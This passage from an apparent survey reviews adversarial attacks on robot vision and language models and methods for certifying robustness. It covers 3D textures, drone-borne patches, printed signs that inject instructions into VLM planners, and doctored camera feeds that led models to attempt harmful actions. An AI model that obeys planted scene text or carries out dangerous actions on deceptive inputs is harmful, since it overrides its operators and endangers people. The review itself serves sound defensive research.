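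The timing of the effect therefore matters as well as its frequency. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) coloured the surface of the object that the robot had to handle, giving more weight to frames in which an encoder's features were changing quickly. In their example, the grasp got the most weight. This texture made OpenVLA fail in 88.1% of LIBERO attempts, compared with 82.1% when all frames counted equally. The model failed in 31.1% of attempts with random noise on the object and in 24.1% with the normal texture.

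### Why a wrist camera defeats flat patches

A fixed camera sees a sheet on the table from the same angle throughout a task, but a camera on the robot's wrist moves towards the sheet, turns, views it at a shallow angle and may lose sight of it. In *Beyond the Patch* (March 2026), Lee, Yoon and colleagues addressed this by designing a texture for a separate solid object. The policy they attacked is a small network without language input, trained by reinforcement learning to bring the gripper to a can of tomato soup. The texture covers a mustard bottle standing nearby and is meant to draw the gripper to the bottle instead.

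Standard robot simulators don't provide gradients for the surface of an object. Lee and colleagues therefore let the simulator draw the scene and a second, differentiable renderer draw the bottle in the same pose. A mask $M$, which is 1 where the bottle is visible and 0 elsewhere, combines the two pictures:

$$I = (1-M)\odot I_{\text{sim}} + M\odot I_{\text{diff}}.$$

The policy then acts on the combined picture for ten steps. For each action, the attacker computes

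$$L = 1-\cos(v,u) + 0.1\,\|p_{\text{adv}}-p_{\text{next}}\| + 0.01\,L_{\text{saliency}},$$

where $v$ is the direction in which the gripper would point after the action, $u$ is the direction from there to the bottle, and the second term is the remaining distance. If distances are in metres, a gripper that points 60 degrees away from the bottle at 40 centimetres scores 0.54 on the first two terms. Pointing straight at it from 30 centimetres scores 0.03. The last term rewards textures that increase the bottle's influence on the action and reduce the can's.

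Because the robot moves in response to the texture, the attack optimises for the views that a misled robot would see. The ten-step runs start between 25 and 80 centimetres from the bottle, with the far starts first. From a distance the camera can resolve only broad shapes, so the optimisation settles those before it adds fine detail for close range. With this order, the robot missed the can in 81.8% of simulated attempts, compared with 75.4% when all distances were mixed and 69.4% when starting with the close ones.

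Drawing the gripper towards the bottle also keeps the bottle in view. When the researchers optimised a texture only to disturb the robot's actions, the robot missed the can in just 15.2% of attempts. They attribute this to the robot recovering once the bottle left the picture. That may not be the whole reason, because this texture also changed the gripper's movements less than a tenth as much, on average, as the one that draws the gripper in.

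To test the effect of shape, they optimised a pattern for the top of a thin block in the same way. The table gives results by viewing angle, with 500 simulated attempts per setting. "Drawn" means the gripper went to the attacker's object, and "missed" means it failed to reach the can, whatever the reason.

| Viewing angle | Flat: drawn | Flat: missed | Solid: drawn | Solid: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
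| 0–10° | 73.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| 30–40° | 46.4% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 74.0% |
| 50–60° | 27.0% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 62.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 44.2% | 34.2% | 56.6% |
| All angles | 39.9% | 60.6% | 57.9% | 69.2% |

When the camera faces the pattern, shape makes little difference. At 80 degrees from head-on, a flat surface shows only 17% of its area, while a bottle still shows one of its sides. But the solid object also loses more than half its effect at steep angles.

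At the steepest angles, the flat patch drew the gripper in 11% of attempts, but the robot missed the can in 44%. The tests started only from positions where the policy could normally succeed. However, they didn't include a random texture as a control, so it isn't clear how many of the other failures the pattern caused. The share of attempts in which the gripper went to the wrong object is better evidence of an adversarial effect.

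Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in a flat patch used against OpenVLA. The model's failure rate dropped from 100% to 67.4% when they changed the camera angle and to 63.4% when they rotated the object. With *Tex3D*'s textures, it stayed between about 81% and 88%.

### Real light, movement and occlusion

Lee's group then put textured cubes and cylinders in front of a Fetch robot with a camera on its wrist. In setting A the robot had to reach the soup can, and in setting B a cube-shaped target. The group ran 30 trials per object in each setting, combining five starting positions of the arm with six positions of the object. A trial counted as "drawn" if the gripper came within 10 centimetres of the attacker's object and was closer to it than to anything else.

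| Condition | A: drawn | A: missed | B: drawn | B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 60.0% | 73.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Cylinder | 73.3% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Object moved during the attempt | 46.7% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 40–70% of the object hidden | 43.3% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
| Dim light (three levels) | 50–53% | 67–70% | 47–50% | 60–63% |
| Bright light (two levels) | 53–57% | 73% | 50–53% | 67% |
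| Changing light from a monitor | 36.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

In simulation, the same objects had drawn the gripper in 72% to 76% of attempts, so the texture kept most of its effect in setting A and about two thirds of it in setting B. For the physical runs, the researchers had varied the lighting during optimisation, which may be why steady dim or bright light made little difference. Light that changed during the attempt weakened the attack more.

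With 30 trials, a measured rate of 60% (18 of 30) means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%. The results in dim and bright light differ by only one or two trials, which could be due to chance. The study doesn't give separate trial counts for movement, occlusion and lighting, although nearly all of those percentages are consistent with 30 trials per condition.

The result for partly hidden objects is perhaps the most informative. With roughly half of the texture covered, the robot still went to the wrong object in about four out of ten trials, so the effect can't depend on one small spot. (Liu and colleagues' simulated sheet also allowed for occlusion.) However, the robot only had to approach an object, not grasp it.

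Chen's group tested *Tex3D* on a Franka arm that picked up and placed 3D-printed objects, with 100 trials per task. When they shifted the objects' positions, the textures made the arm fail in about 67% of trials, compared with 41% to 51% for flat patches. Optimising the flat patches over many views with EOT raised their failure rate to between 50% and 57%, still below that of the textures. In simulation, JPEG compression, blur, added noise and reduced colour depth left the textures' failure rate at about 87%, whereas compression had almost neutralised DRIFT's patch. *Tex3D* assigns colours to the corners of the object's mesh and blends them in between, which probably leaves little fine detail for such processing to remove.

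### Patches carried by a drone

An attacker who can move the pattern doesn't need it to work from every side. In *Flying Adversarial Patches* (May 2023), Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues proposed mounting a patch on one drone to mislead another. The target drone follows a person, using a small network called PULP-Frontnet to estimate the person's position from a greyscale image of 160 × 96 pixels. It moves to keep the person in the centre of the picture. If a patch makes the network place the person a metre to one side, the drone flies that way.

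The attacker chooses several false positions $\bar p_k$ and optimises the patch $P$ together with a size and location in the image, $T_k$, for each of them:

$$\min_{P,\,T_1,\dots,T_K}\;\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{C\in S}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\bar p_k - f(\text{place}(C,P,T_k))\big\|_2 .$$

Here $C$ is one of the stored camera images in the set $S$. The result is a patch and a set of instructions for the attacking drone, because each $T_k$ determines where the drone must hover to produce the false reading. The May study tested this only on stored images.

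*Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, August 2023) extended the method to several patches and added random perspective distortion to imitate the effect of airflow on the printed patches. The researchers again used stored images to compare up to five patches and ten false positions. In the real flights, one drone carried two printed patches, one on each side, and tried to lead the victim along a smooth curve that reached half a metre to the left and right.

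With only a person to follow, the victim was on average 0.57 metres away from the attacker's curve. The average distance was 0.47 metres with only the attacking drone in view and 0.34 metres with both. The standard deviations were between 0.22 and 0.25 metres, and Hanfeld and colleagues don't report how many flights they made. The 0.34-metre figure is also misleading, because in the second half of that experiment the victim went back to following the person, whose path happened to bring the victim closer to the curve.

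The researchers blame the large errors on drag from the paper patches, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast. If the curve was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have been about 0.32 metres from it on average. The flights show that a printed patch could distract the victim from a person, but not that the attacker had the "full control" the method aims for.

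## Printed words and altered scenes that mislead robots run by general-purpose models

An adversarial texture on a bottle looks like an odd pattern to a person, but some robots can also be misled by a sign that any passer-by could read. These robots plan with a general *vision-language model* (VLM), the kind of model that answers questions about photographs in a chatbot. The VLM receives the camera image and the operator's command and returns a decision in words, such as "stop" or "put the banana in the blue basket", which ordinary control software then carries out. Developers use VLMs because they can often cope with situations that nobody planned for. But VLMs can also read, and they may treat words in the scene as instructions.

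The attacks described so far make a network compute misleading features. A printed sign can mislead a model even when it recognises everything in the image correctly, including the words, because the model follows the words as instructions or treats them as true. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*, a term from chatbots, where text in a document can override the user's request. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists prompt injection through printed text separately from patches and textures.

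### Signs that override the camera

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, searched for signs that change a VLM's decision in three tasks. In the first, a drone must choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing. In the second, a driving system called DriveLM has the VLM answer a series of questions about road images and ends with an action such as braking. In the third, a drone using a tracking system called CloudTrack looks for a particular police car. The attacker tries to make the VLM choose the wrong roof, action or car.

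The attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software, but can query the model and see its answers. The attacker also knows the task and the developer's standing instructions to the model, which is a fairly generous assumption. Let $I_i$ be one of $n$ images, $p$ the text given to the model $f$, and $y'_i$ the answer the attacker wants. A sign $\pi$ consists of words and colours, and $g(I_i,\pi)$ is the image with the sign added. The attacker looks for the sign that produces the wanted answer on the most images:

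$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(p,\,g(I_i,\pi)) = y'_i\big].$$

The search scores each sign by how many images it works on, so a sign that works on 14 of 20 images beats one that works on 9. It needs no gradients. It tries many signs and concentrates on the kinds that score well. Using many images serves the same purpose as EOT does for patches. In the landing task, signs tailored to a single image worked on 84% of the images they were made for but only 48% of new ones. Signs designed for many images at once worked on 73% of the images they were made for and 71% of new ones.

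The paper's introduction gives success rates of 68.1% for drone landing, 81.8% for DriveLM and 95.5% for CloudTrack, and UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) repeats them. The paper's results section gives slightly different figures for landing and CloudTrack. The table below uses that section's results for images not used in the search, along with its results for a small robotic car. Each figure is the share of answers that matched the attacker's target.

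| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robotic car, sign to the side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, looks less vulnerable than GPT-4o, but it also makes the attacker's preferred mistake more often than GPT-4o when there is no sign. On DriveLM, the sign raised InternVL's rate of that mistake by only 18 percentage points, and the rates with and without the sign both have standard deviations of about 15 points. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

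In the robotic car test, a second vehicle blocked the way and the right answer was to stop. The researchers printed the signs and photographed them with the car's own camera in different positions and light. The percentages seem to count the model's answers to these photographs rather than collisions. Printing the signs weakened the attack little, if at all, although the car's task was not identical to DriveLM's. Wang and colleagues' patch lost much more of its effect outside simulation. This difference is unsurprising because people design letters to stay legible at different distances and in different light.

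Burbano's group also ran the landing task in a flight simulator, where the camera's view changed as the drone descended. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it landed on the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs with a sign. New images during the descent didn't correct the mistake because the sign was in them too.

### Obeying a sign and believing one

GPT-4o's explanations of its answers suggest that it had perceived the scene correctly. In the robotic-car test, it described the vehicle ahead and mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. Similarly, DriveLM chose to turn towards people on a crossing, although its other answers still identified them.

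The police-car example is a little different because the model relied on a label rather than following an order. The researchers digitally added false lettering to a civilian sports car, and the model picked it over an unmarked police cruiser. A person in a hurry might have made the same mistake.

If reading were all that mattered, a sign's colours would make no difference once the model could make out the words. In the landing test, GPT-4o chose the wrong roof 6% of the time when the colours were optimised but the words were poorly chosen. With well-chosen words in plain colours the rate was 26%, and with both optimised it was 73%. The words matter more, but the model's response also depends on how they look, so a sign is partly an ordinary visual attack as well. (The study has no test with a neutral sign. The 6% result partly makes up for that, because it shows that a sign with unsuitable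 text does little in this task.)

### Which notes a planner follows

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, did include a neutral sign. The four engineers, from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, set up a sorting task with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets. The correct action was always to put a fruit in the blue basket. They placed a printed note on the table, photographed the scene from above and asked a VLM for a plan. A robot arm stood at the table but never moved, so the study measured only the VLM's decisions.

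The experiment used 20 hostile notes and one friendly greeting, each in three table layouts and with three versions of the operator's command. Three models each ran every combination ten times, for a total of 5,670 trials. An attack counted as successful only if the model chose both the item and the basket that the note was meant to make it choose. The table groups the notes by type and averages the results over the three commands.

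| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General label, no instruction to the robot | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Replacement for the sorting rule | 6.7% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Claim to come from an authority | 72.2% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| Contradiction of the command | 29.1% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| All hostile notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Friendly greeting | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Because the greeting had no effect, the content of the notes must have caused the changes. The overall averages understate the risk, since an attacker would use the most effective of the 20 notes, which worked in 80% of trials on average across the three models.

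The study is also less precise than a reader might assume from the number of trials. The researchers set the models to give their most likely answer each time, so asking the same question ten times mostly produces the same answer. Each model faced only 180 distinct combinations of hostile note, layout and command, and the layout made little difference.

Notes that replaced the sorting rule never worked when the command named the blue basket directly. When a more detailed command gave the whole rule and left the model to apply it, these notes succeeded in 20% of trials with GPT-4o and 38% with Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that a stated rule gives the note something to overwrite.

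In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The researchers take this to mean that the models knowingly deferred to it. That goes a bit far, because the answer format put the explanation after the item and the basket, so it may be a justification of a choice already made. But the explanations do show that the models read the note correctly.

The paper also argues that Qwen is safer only because it attends less to text, and that it complies whenever it mentions a note. The paper's percentages don't support this. Qwen followed a hostile note in 90 trials and explicitly rejected the note in roughly 345 others, so it complied in about a fifth of the cases in which it mentioned the note. The same calculation gives 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen seems better at rejecting notes, at least the ones in these trials.

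Simple defences worked well. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen. Asking the same model to check the plan in a separate query cut it to 4.1%, 2.9% and zero respectively. Software that found and covered all text before the model saw the image stopped every attack. However, the researchers didn't design new notes to get past these defences. Covering all text would also make the robot useless for jobs such as picking out a medicine by its label, and a self-driving car has to read road signs.

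### Dangerous instructions and a doctored camera feed

A general-purpose model can refuse a dangerous instruction only if it recognises the danger, and often only the camera image shows it. In November 2026, Robocurve, a public benefit corporation that measures how well AI and robots do real-world tasks, published a test of this called RoboSpoof. It covered two models from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google, according to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026). Each model controlled two robot arms and received images from three low-resolution cameras.

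The researchers themselves gave the dangerous instructions and altered the camera feed. They used five hazardous tasks, including one with a knife and a baby doll. Each model attempted each task 12 times under each of three conditions, with plain images, blurred images or images edited to make the objects look harmless. This gave 300 trials per condition. ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* reports how many trials led to an attempt at the dangerous action.

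| Camera feed | Attempts in 300 trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 | 88% |
| Edited to look harmless | 291 | 97% |

The 97% is the least surprising of these results. In the doll task, the instruction referred only to the object on the table, and the edited feed showed a piece of fruit there. A kitchen robot should accept an instruction to put a knife into fruit, so the model's decision was reasonable given the images it received. The published results don't include how often the same models attempt a harmless task, so we can't judge whether 97% is high. An attacker who can replace objects in the feed has the same deep access as one who adds a digital perturbation.

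Blurring removed detail from the images without adding anything false, and the models still went ahead in nearly nine out of ten trials. They seem to have treated scenes with no visible hazard as safe, instead of stopping or asking for a better view. A dirty or badly focused lens could cause the same failure without an attacker.

The 27% for plain images isn't reassuring either. In an earlier Robocurve test, in September 2026, two of the newest models received dangerous instructions with unaltered images. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that they attempted the action in 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task with a doll. The tasks differed between the two tests, and the models may have too, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the share of refusals depends a lot on the task. Not all attempts in the September test succeeded.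 GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 actions it attempted, and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80.

### Where stable features stop helping

The stable encoder that Melis and colleagues called for should help against faint pixel noise, but it may not help against a legible sign. Two notes that differ by one short word may have nearly identical pixels, yet a robot that reads labels needs different features for them. A stable representation is supposed to ignore changes that are irrelevant to the task. Whether a note is relevant depends on who put it there and whether that person is allowed to give the robot orders, and the image usually doesn't show either.

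With more stable features, a model might respond to a sign's words in the same way whatever their colour, which would remove the advantage that Burbano's group gained from choosing colours. That could weaken the optimised signs, or it could make plain black-and-white signs as effective as the optimised ones are now.

A guarantee about small changes to an image doesn't cover replacing an object in the feed, because that changes the image a lot. Blur removes information. If a blurred doll and a blurred loaf of bread produce almost the same image, a stable encoder has to give them almost the same features, and no later part of the model can tell them apart. It would help if the robot could recognise that it can't see well enough and ask, as iCub could with its reject option.

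Someone can also alter the real scene so that the camera image is accurate but the robot's usual movement becomes dangerous. Suppose a robot has learned to slide a mug across a table, and somebody puts a lit candle in the mug's path. *EnvTrap* (2026) tests such changes with 143 scene templates, each with a safe version, a hazardous version and a "null trap" version, which presumably looks similarly altered but adds no hazard. Both VLA models and policies that predict how the scene will change tended to carry out the usual action despite the hazard. Adding a safety module trained to take consequences into account lowered the rate at which robots triggered the hazard by 76.3 percentage points in simulation and 62.9 points on physical robots. With the module, the simulated robots still completed more than 77% of the safe tasks.

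## What a stable representation is and what can be guaranteed about it

Melis and colleagues wanted an encoder that turns small image changes into small feature changes. A *Lipschitz bound* makes this precise. If $\phi(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$, the encoder is $L$-Lipschitz when

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x-x'\|_2 \quad \text{for every pair of images } x, x'.$$

With a stability bound of $L$, the features never move more than $L$ times as far as the image. If $L$ is 0.1, an attacker who changes the image by an l2 distance of 10 in any direction can move the features by at most 1. The bound has to hold for every pair of images, because an attacker looks for exceptions.

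### From stable features to a fixed label

Suppose a linear classifier sits on top of the encoder, as in the original iCub system, and gives object $k$ the score $w_k\cdot\phi(x)+b_k$. Let $m_j$ be the winning object's lead over a rival $j$, called the *margin*. If the attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the margin changes by

$$(w_y-w_j)\cdot\big(\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\big),$$

where $y$ is the winner. A product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the margin can fall by at most $\|w_y-w_j\|\,L\,\|\delta\|$. The rival can't overtake the winner as long as

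$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{m_j}{L\,\|w_y-w_j\|}.$$

The *certified radius* is the smallest of these limits over all rivals. In the earlier example, the bottle of detergent scored 0.8, the cup −0.3 and the plate −0.6. If $L$ is 0.1 and the weight difference has length 2 for the cup and 4 for the plate, the limits are 1.1/0.2 = 5.5 and 1.4/0.4 = 3.5. The radius is therefore 3.5, the limit for the plate, even though the cup has the higher score. This is why *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also checks the rivals one by one.

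*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on such networks, applies the bound to the scores instead of the features. The difference between two scores can change by at most √2 times the distance that the whole list of scores moves, so the radius is $m/(\sqrt{2}L)$. A given network may withstand changes larger than this radius, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) proves that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the margin and $L$ alone.

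A small $L$ means little by itself. Dividing all features by 1,000 makes $L$ 1,000 times smaller, but the classifier then needs weights 1,000 times larger to give the same scores, so the radius does not change.

The iCub measurement shows how badly a test with random noise can mislead here. Random noise moved the features 0.0022 times as far as the image, and adversarial noise moved them 0.2386 times as far. Melis and colleagues don't report margins, so let the margin and the length of the weight difference both be 1. Using the random figure for $L$ then gives a radius of about 455, and using the adversarial figure gives about 4.2. Even the smaller radius isn't guaranteed, because a better attack might move the features further. The true $L$ is therefore at least 0.2386, and the formula can certify a radius of at most 4.2. Attacks can only lower this ceiling. A guarantee needs an upper bound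 on $L$, which has to come from the mathematics of the network.

(These distances are on the 0–255 pixel scale. The rest of this section uses the 0–1 scale, on which 4.2 becomes 0.016.)

### Features that ignore too much

An encoder that produces the same numbers for every image has an $L$ of zero, so it is perfectly stable but useless. The features also have to differ between images that call for different actions, which limits how large a radius can sensibly be.

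Suppose a robot has to notice a screw on a table. The screw covers 5 × 5 pixels, or 75 color values, and differs from the table by about 0.3 per value. The images with and without the screw are therefore 0.3 × √75 ≈ 2.6 apart. A system guaranteed to answer "no screw" for every image within 3 of the empty table will miss this screw. For the system to be right about both images, the radii within which it guarantees each answer can't add up to more than 2.6.

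In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that they could change what almost any image showed without changing an ordinary network's internal activations. The same networks were also too sensitive to changes that didn't matter. The researchers blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right class but not for registering everything that distinguishes the classes.

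Training a classifier for robustness can make it less robust. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of test images, a certificate guaranteed that the classifier would give the correct label and keep it under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers then looked for changes within that limit that made people see a different digit. One automated method found the most similar image of a different digit in the dataset, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. They also altered some images by hand. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate still held mathematically, because the classifier kept its original label,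 even though the correct label had changed.

A limit of 0.4 is very large for digits that are nearly black and white. At 0.3, people changed their answer on only about a quarter of the altered digits, and the usual limits for photographs are far smaller. This makes the digit result less alarming for cameras, though it doesn't remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues report that even models trained to resist changes below 0.1 were more prone to this kind of error than undefended ones. They also prove that building a distance measure that always ranks images the way people do would be as hard as building a perfect classifier. Any fixed pixel limit therefore only approximates which changes don't matter.

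*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compared four image classifiers trained to resist attack with human judgment. It used 1,008 images generated so that two of the four classifiers confidently disagreed, for example about whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice among the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

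The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them matched whichever label a person chose, and the average over the four had to be about 50%. The comparison does show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. A network can therefore resist small changes and still put the boundaries between categories where people wouldn't.

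### The price in accuracy

Robust networks also make more mistakes on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the dataset and the attack limit. On ImageNet the gap was 8.5 points. Robust models were more accurate than their counterparts in only two cases, both times by 0.4 points. This tradeoff is awkward for a robot, because it makes extra mistakes every day in return for protection against an attack that may never come.

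In principle, a classifier can be stable without losing accuracy when the classes are well separated. Suppose every image of a cup is at least $2r$ away from every image of a detergent. Half the difference between an image's distance to the nearest cup and its distance to the nearest detergent is a 1-Lipschitz function of the image. It is at least $r$ for every detergent and at most $-r$ for every cup, so its sign classifies all of them correctly with a certified radius of $r$. According to Brau and colleagues, some networks with bounded layers can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, which includes this one. But computing this function exactly requires knowing every possible image of both objects, and in practice a network has to estimate the shape of each class from examples.

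More training examples help. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training data for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, raised certified accuracy by about five points. They also cite an adversarially trained model that reached 74% accuracy under attack using 300 million computer-generated images. The trend fitted in that work levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, a billion times what the model had used.

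One way to lose less accuracy is to combine an ordinary classifier with a robust one, as *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) does. In Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 comparison, a hybrid of this kind came closest to the best ordinary model, trailing it by 4.3 points. Designers can also choose how much accuracy to give up. The networks in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which label every pixel of an image, have a training setting that trades accuracy against the size of the guarantees.

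### Training for stability

The method that Melis and colleagues pointed to was *stability training*, from Zheng, Song and colleagues' *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016). It adds a penalty to the normal loss:

$$L(f(x),y)+\alpha\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2, \qquad x'=x+\text{random noise}.$$

The first term keeps the features useful, which prevents training from reducing the penalty to zero by making the features constant. The second pulls the features of an image and its noisy copy together, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The method was meant to make networks less sensitive to compression, resizing and cropping.

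Random noise is a poor choice of $x'$ against an attacker, because it barely changes the input along the few directions in which an encoder like the iCub's is most sensitive. The obvious fix is to use an attack to generate $x'$.

*Adversarial training* does this with the label instead of the features. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* writes it as a contest between two optimisations:

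$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part is an ordinary attack on each training image. The outer part adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the network labels the altered image correctly, and the two alternate throughout training. The four classifiers that Reznik's group tested were trained this way, with three steps of projected gradient descent per image and a limit of 4/255.

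Three steps usually won't find the worst perturbation, so the training minimises something smaller than the true worst-case loss. The finished network has no guarantee, and testers can only attack it and count the inputs it still gets right. That count is too high if they miss a better attack, while a certified count is too low if the certificate is loose. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true accuracy lies between the two.

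The objective also doesn't directly limit how far the features move, so they may still move a long way in directions that don't affect this classifier's output. That is harmless until somebody trains a new action head on the encoder, because the new head might rely on those directions.

### Layers that can't amplify

A designer can build the network so that $L$ is known in advance. Most layers multiply their input by a matrix $W$, which can stretch a change by at most a factor of its largest singular value, called its *spectral norm*. Common activation functions never increase distances, so the $L$ of the whole network is at most the product of its layers' spectral norms.

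For an ordinary network, this product is usually far larger than the true $L$. Suppose one layer doubles the first of its two inputs and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true $L$ is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. With dozens of layers, the overestimate multiplies until the certified radius is practically zero. Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, as *LiST* notes, which rules it out for large networks.

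Designers therefore limit every layer to a gain of at most 1. They can divide each matrix by its spectral norm, penalise matrices that deviate from the limit, or use only *orthogonal* matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Orthogonal layers also make the product of the layers' gains a much better estimate of the whole network's gain, because no layer shrinks a change that another layer then stretches.

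Training must then widen the margins, since a network with a known $L$ but tiny margins can be certified only within a tiny radius. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ordinary network has a large margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network's margin shrinks slowly and at a bounded rate, and its certified radius is 0.24.

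This approach is hard to apply to the models that now control robots. OpenVLA's encoders and its language model are transformers, whose *attention* layers multiply numbers computed from the image by one another. Like the slope of $x^2$, the gain of such a product grows with its input, so it has no upper bound. Pixel values are bounded, so a finite $L$ may well exist for real images, but it could be enormous. Researchers have built attention layers with bounded gain, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of the better convolutional networks.

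Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use shifts instead of attention. Their network passes information between neighbouring parts of the image by moving some of the features one position sideways, up or down. A shift only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every length. They prove that shifts, with or without a change of sign, are the only filters applied to one channel at a time that preserve every length. The design is simple enough to train at two billion parameters, while most earlier certified networks had fewer than a hundred million.

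A certificate can also be wrong because of how software computes it. A common shortcut approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check of one published implementation that certified 98.42% of test images for a digit classifier. Attacks found more adversarial examples within the certified radius than would be possible if the certificates were correct.

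### Voting over noisy copies

*Randomised smoothing* gets a guarantee without touching the inside of the network. The system makes many copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, classifies them all and returns the most frequent label. Let $p_a$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_b$ the probability of the runner-up. The theorem, which Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, take from earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, says that the vote can't change within an l2 distance of

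$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $p_a$ is 0.9 and the runner-up gets the remaining 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is about 0.64.

It works because the noise hides the attacker's change. When the change is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap almost completely, so any network must give each label nearly the same share of votes for both images. Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz bound. Each label's share of the vote, expressed in standard deviations, can change at most $1/\sigma$ times as fast as the image, however erratic the underlying network is.

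More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes the vote less decisive. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, the noise is half the range from black to white, and few networks recognise anything in such a picture. A common remedy is to clean each copy first with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The cleaned copies don't look quite like real photographs, because the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues searched for the noise that most confused the classifier after cleaning, and trained the classifier on those cases.

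Nobody can compute $p_a$ exactly, so the system estimates it by sampling. Hedayatnia's group used 10,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% risk that a certificate is too large. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, they can only show at this confidence that $p_a$ exceeds 0.9993, which corresponds to 3.2 standard deviations, so no image can get a radius above $3.2\sigma$. At OpenVLA's speed of six images a second, processing 10,000 copies would take 28 minutes per action. A robot that needs only the vote, without the certificate, could use far fewer copies.

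### How large the guarantees are

The table gives the best ImageNet results among these studies. "Within the limit" is the share of images that get the correct label and keep it under any permitted change. In the last row, it is the share that get the correct label and keep it under the attacks that testers tried.

| Method | Evidence | Limit | Unaltered images | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
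| LipNeXt | Proof | l2, 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | Proof | l2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
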